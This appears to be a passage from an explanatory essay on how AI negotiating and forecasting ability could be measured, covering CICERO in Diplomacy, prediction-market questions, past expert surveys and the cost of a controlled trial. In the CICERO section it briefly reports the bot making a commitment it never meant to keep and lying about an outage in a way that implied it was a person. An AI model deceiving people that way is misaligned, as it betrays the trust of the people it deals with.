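Even someone with the complete file on an AI's negotiation couldn't see what deal a human would have struck. Suppose a deal creates $60m of value for the parties to divide, and professionals get half of it on average, or $30m, while an AI system averages 55%, or $33m. Luck and differences between buyers might easily move a professional's result by $9m in either direction. The AI's $3m advantage is worth having, but nobody could detect it in a single deal.

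Human help can also be hard to see. In the power-plant negotiation, one suggestion about the process broke a deadlock. If an employee had typed that suggestion into an AI negotiator's instructions, the other side would have seen only the AI proposing it. Counting the messages people wrote wouldn't show how much they helped, because a single message out of a thousand can save a deal.

A forecaster can reduce such disputes by stating what help is allowed. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a forecast, made with 80% confidence, that AI would not be able to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. The rules allowed no special training and only generic supporting software. By August 2026, the reviewer thought the forecast had already proved wrong, because Anthropic's Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The reviewer still had to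 judge whether that was close enough to a child's time.

Nobody can check a forecast of 2056 for thirty years, and a forecast of "never" can be proved wrong but not right. Deadlines can also give a nearly correct forecast a bad score. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event that happens a week after the date in the question.

### CICERO and the value of talk

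The board game Diplomacy avoids many of these problems, because a website can record every message and move, and each game ends with a score. As Meta explains, seven players each start with a European power in 1901 and try to control most of the map. They make alliances in private, and their agreements aren't binding.

Meta's CICERO (2022) had a strategy engine that chose moves and a fairly small language model that wrote messages to match. According to *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, Meta trained the language model on text from the internet and then on more than 40,000 games of Diplomacy played by people. Meta labelled the messages in those games with the moves they referred to, so that the strategy engine could later steer what the model wrote. Filters removed messages that contained errors.

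CICERO scored more than twice the human average online, which put it in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this success meant that AI had learned to negotiate.

Researchers ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, and let only three of the seven players send messages. Depending on the game, those three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. The best kind of communication gained a player 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points) over random messages, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia. The true effect of communication could easily have been zero.

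Wongkamjan and colleagues also had people play against CICERO in two dozen games, which took over 200 hours of the players' time. CICERO won nearly all of them, even against top players. But people could reliably tell that it was an AI, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were. It therefore seems to have won mainly through its choice of moves.

CICERO sometimes deceived people. *AI Deception* (2023) describes it making a commitment that it never intended to keep, and explaining a ten-minute outage with a lie that implied it was a person with a girlfriend. A system that rarely lies can still tell a few bad lies, so a company choosing a negotiator would want to know how often it lies and how serious the lies are, but the score doesn't measure either.

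### What would count as "superhuman"

Metaculus users have been forecasting a stronger result since July 2022, in answer to *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy?* (2022). An early forecast was 20 November 2025. In August 2025, the median answer was 26 November 2026. By November 2025, the forecast was 11 July 2027, almost 20 months later than the early one, after a period of rapid progress in AI.

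Some of that movement happens automatically as time passes without the event. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance by September 2025, 50% by 26 November 2026 and 75% by 12 September 2028. Suppose someone accepted those figures and then learned only that the event hadn't happened by 26 November 2026. They would have to discard the half of the probability before that date. Half of the remainder lies before 12 September 2028, so that would become their new median, almost two years later than the old one.

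The word "superhuman" could mean better than the average player or better than the best, and the title doesn't specify whether players can talk. If they can't, AI arguably passed the test years ago. A member of Meta's team reported in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that its bot Diplodocus had come first in a 200-game tournament without dialogue. The word "revealed" also complicates checking, because a company could have a superhuman system and not publish the result.

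The play-money prediction market Manifold has a more precise question, *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players in Diplomacy by 2028?* Its test is based on CICERO's result but has a lower standard.

| | Metaculus | Manifold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which AI | Any | A general-purpose model without special training for Diplomacy |
| Standard | "Superhuman" | Above the average human score |
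| Test | The title doesn't specify one | 40 games on webDiplomacy.net |
| Would CICERO's result from 2022 count? | Perhaps, depending on the meaning of "superhuman" | No, because Meta trained it for the game |
| Latest reading | July 2027, in November 2025 | 56%, in April 2026 |

Both questions were still open at the time. The price on Manifold was 60% in January 2025 and hardly changed in more than a year. The market had only 12 traders by April 2026, so it may not have received much attention.

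Even Manifold's rules are open to dispute. A model exactly as good as the average player would have roughly an even chance of beating the average over 40 games. The rules don't limit the number of attempts, and in three independent series the model would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rules exclude special training but don't mention special software, which can make a large difference. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets ordinary language models play the full game with messages. The program lists the legal moves and finds the nearest enemy units. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage attacks, a small model went from winning three games in ten to winning nine in ten, without further training.

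Their results don't show how close such models are to Manifold's standard, because no people played. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, and 6% to 14% of its orders were invalid. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The final score in Diplomacy is a poor measure of negotiating. OpenAI's o3 clearly beat another leading model, Kimi K2, when players could not talk. When they could, its lead shrank from 3.1 points to 0.65, which is small enough to be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was less likely to take territory from its allies because it had good relationships with them. That restraint may lower a player's score in Diplomacy, but a company would want it in a partner for a ten-year licence.

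A "yes" to either question would show that AI can compete with people in a game that mixes talk with strategy, but not that it can learn what a principal wants or draft a contract that binds a reluctant partner. The licence seller also doesn't know what terms the buyer's directors would accept, whereas Diplomacy players can see every piece on the map.

### When AI will forecast better than people

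Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* (2021) should be easier to resolve than a question about negotiation, because the site already scores everyone's forecasts. The question opened in April 2021 and could stay open until 2300. The median forecast moved from August 2030 in one reading to September 2031 in a later one.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Winning one tournament may not make AI "better than humans" at forecasting, though Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* presents the result as another case of machines overtaking humans at a skill.

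Specialists still disagree about whether AI forecasts as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a public leaderboard to argue that it likely does. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that the superforecasters' results are two years old and that the newer models answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions but notes that it may still be worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the economy.

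The forecast date also depends heavily on the wording. Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* had a forecast of 98%, but it requires only a single tournament win by the end of 2029. When Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI would be "amongst the best forecasters", the median answer was February 2028, from only 17 people. The wording "better than humans" produced a forecast of 2031. Forecasts of when AI will be "able to negotiate" would have the same problem, probably more severely, because negotiators don't have a public scoreboard.

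Metaculus annuls some questions, meaning it cancels them without a yes or no. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, compared with about 4% of questions written by their own AI system, though their company sells forecasting. One of the AI-written questions failed because a US government shutdown stopped the collection of the data needed to answer it. Metaculus annulled *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question about training runs of at least 10²⁶ calculations, although users had given a "yes" a 90% chance.

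### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey of AI researchers looked very accurate at first. It had 352 respondents and covered 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the survey's median forecasts with what had happened by June 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than expected and six were late. AI reached the history essay milestone in 2023, as forecast.

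Researchers answered the same questions in 2022 and scored much worse. When Alexander marked their answers in June 2023, nine milestones had already happened, all earlier than the researchers' median dates. But the earliest of those dates was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late.

The better evidence is that eight of the nine milestones were met so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have been met that early. But ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, accounted for five of the nine, so the eight early milestones may be closer to one big surprise than to eight separate mistakes.

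Some respondents also seemed not to know what AI could already do. A poker program beat leading players in 2019, but in 2022 the median forecast for that achievement was 2027. Experts asked about negotiation could make the same mistake, especially if companies keep their results confidential.

Alexander suspects that people often choose a distance that sounds reasonable and then repeat it. If a forecaster always says "fifteen years", the predicted date keeps moving and never arrives, so nobody can prove them wrong. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could be due to chance.

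More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel misjudged a hard programming test. The median expert forecast a top score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The model had solved five, and the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The four-year error is therefore a difference of about three problems, which makes it weaker evidence of a general bias than it sounds. However, the Institute also found underestimates on three other benchmarks, so the miss wasn't isolated.

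Open forecasting platforms have done better than guessing on questions about AI. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI. Open Philanthropy notes that this analysis covered only 64 questions, and that Metaculus did worse on AI than on its questions as a whole.

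Judging a forecaster takes many resolved questions. If events that someone gives a 60% chance happen 70% of the time, it would take about 180 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap* compared AI forecasters with professionals on 96 questions. The professionals scored higher, but the comparison couldn't establish which group was better. Forecasts about long negotiations will produce far fewer results than that, so readers will have to judge forecasters by their past accuracy on benchmarks instead.

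### A question that could be checked

A usable question about multi-stage negotiation might be, "In a trial that finishes before 1 January 2032, will an AI system selling drug licences obtain an average pie share no more than 0.05 below that of professional negotiators?" The question's writers would have to set rules in advance for resolving likely disputes.

| Likely argument | Rule |
| --- | --- |
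| The negotiation was too simple | It lasts at least six months and runs from first contact through outline terms, fact-checking, drafting and approval to one renegotiation |
| Nobody can see the talks | The drugs are invented, and the organisers publish all messages and contracts afterwards |
| A human might have done better | A random draw decides whether an AI or a professional represents each seller |
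| People secretly helped the AI | Both kinds of negotiator may consult the same principal and lawyer, and the organisers record every contact |
| The AI took a large share of a poor deal | The organisers measure the share against the largest possible pie, and failed talks count as zero |
| The AI was lucky | The whole 95% confidence interval for the AI's average minus the professionals' average must lie above −0.05 |
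| The AI's developer marked its own work | Independent judges, named beforehand, apply the rules |

The question also needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the trial. If the question then resolves as "no", a forecaster who expects excellent AI negotiators but no funding for the trial should give a low probability, which readers will mistake for doubt about AI. If the question is annulled, the probability reflects AI's ability, but forecasters may spend five years on a question that is never scored. It would be better to ask separately whether anyone will run the trial and what the result will be if they do.

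### What the trial would cost

The size of the trial depends on how much results vary between negotiations and how small a difference it has to detect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* / *δ*)²

where *n* is the number of negotiations in each group, *σ* is the standard deviation of the pie share and *δ* is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a difference of 0.05, *n* is about 141.

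If each negotiation takes 200 hours of a professional buyer's time, the two groups need 2 × 141 × 200 = 56,400 hours. The human sellers would need another 28,200 hours if they worked as long as the buyers. At $200 an hour, the total comes to about $17m, before paying for the lawyers, the judges or the AI.

The organisers could save money by designing the trial to detect only differences of 0.10 or more, which would take about 35 negotiations per group and 14,000 buyer hours. But on a $60m pie, 0.10 is worth $6m per licence, and a company would want to know about much smaller gaps. Cutting each negotiation to 40 buyer hours would reduce the original total to 11,280 hours, but it would also remove some of the length that the trial is supposed to test. The cost rises quickly if results vary more than assumed. A standard deviation of 0.20 would require about 250 negotiations per group.

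Even the full trial could produce the wrong result. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would have about an 80% chance of passing, while one whose true average was 0.05 lower than theirs would have a 2.5% chance. The trial could also miss rare disasters. An AI that left a ruinous loophole in one contract in a hundred would have about a 24% chance (0.99¹⁴¹) of leaving none in its 141 contracts.

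### What one result would teach

Suppose one camp gives a 70% chance that AI will reach this standard by the end of 2031, and another gives 10%. Success would favour the first camp by 7 to 1, because that camp considered it seven times as likely (0.7 / 0.1). Failure would favour the second camp by only 3 to 1 (0.9 / 0.3). Success would be stronger evidence because it would surprise the second camp more than failure would surprise the first.

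How far readers should change their minds depends on what they believed beforehand. They multiply their initial odds by 7 after a success or divide them by 3 after a failure.

| Belief in the first camp beforehand | After success | After failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% |
| 90% | 98% | 75% |

These ratios assume that the trial is always right. Suppose instead that a capable AI passes 80% of the time and an incapable one passes 2.5% of the time. The chance of a pass is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.025, or about 57%, on the first camp's view and about 10% on the second's. A pass now favours the first camp by about 5.5 to 1, while a fail favours the second by only about 2 to 1. After a fail, someone who began undecided would still give the first camp about a one-in-three chance of being right.

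A failure in 2031 would be weak evidence about who is right between people who expect success in the 2040s and those who say "never". If the first group gives a 10% chance of success by 2031 and the second gives 1%, a failure favours "never" by only 1.1 to 1. If the second group's objection is that boards won't accept machines, even a success wouldn't prove them wrong, because the trial pays its buyers to take part. A better test of that objection would be to offer companies an AI system that had already passed the trial and count how many let it negotiate a real licence.
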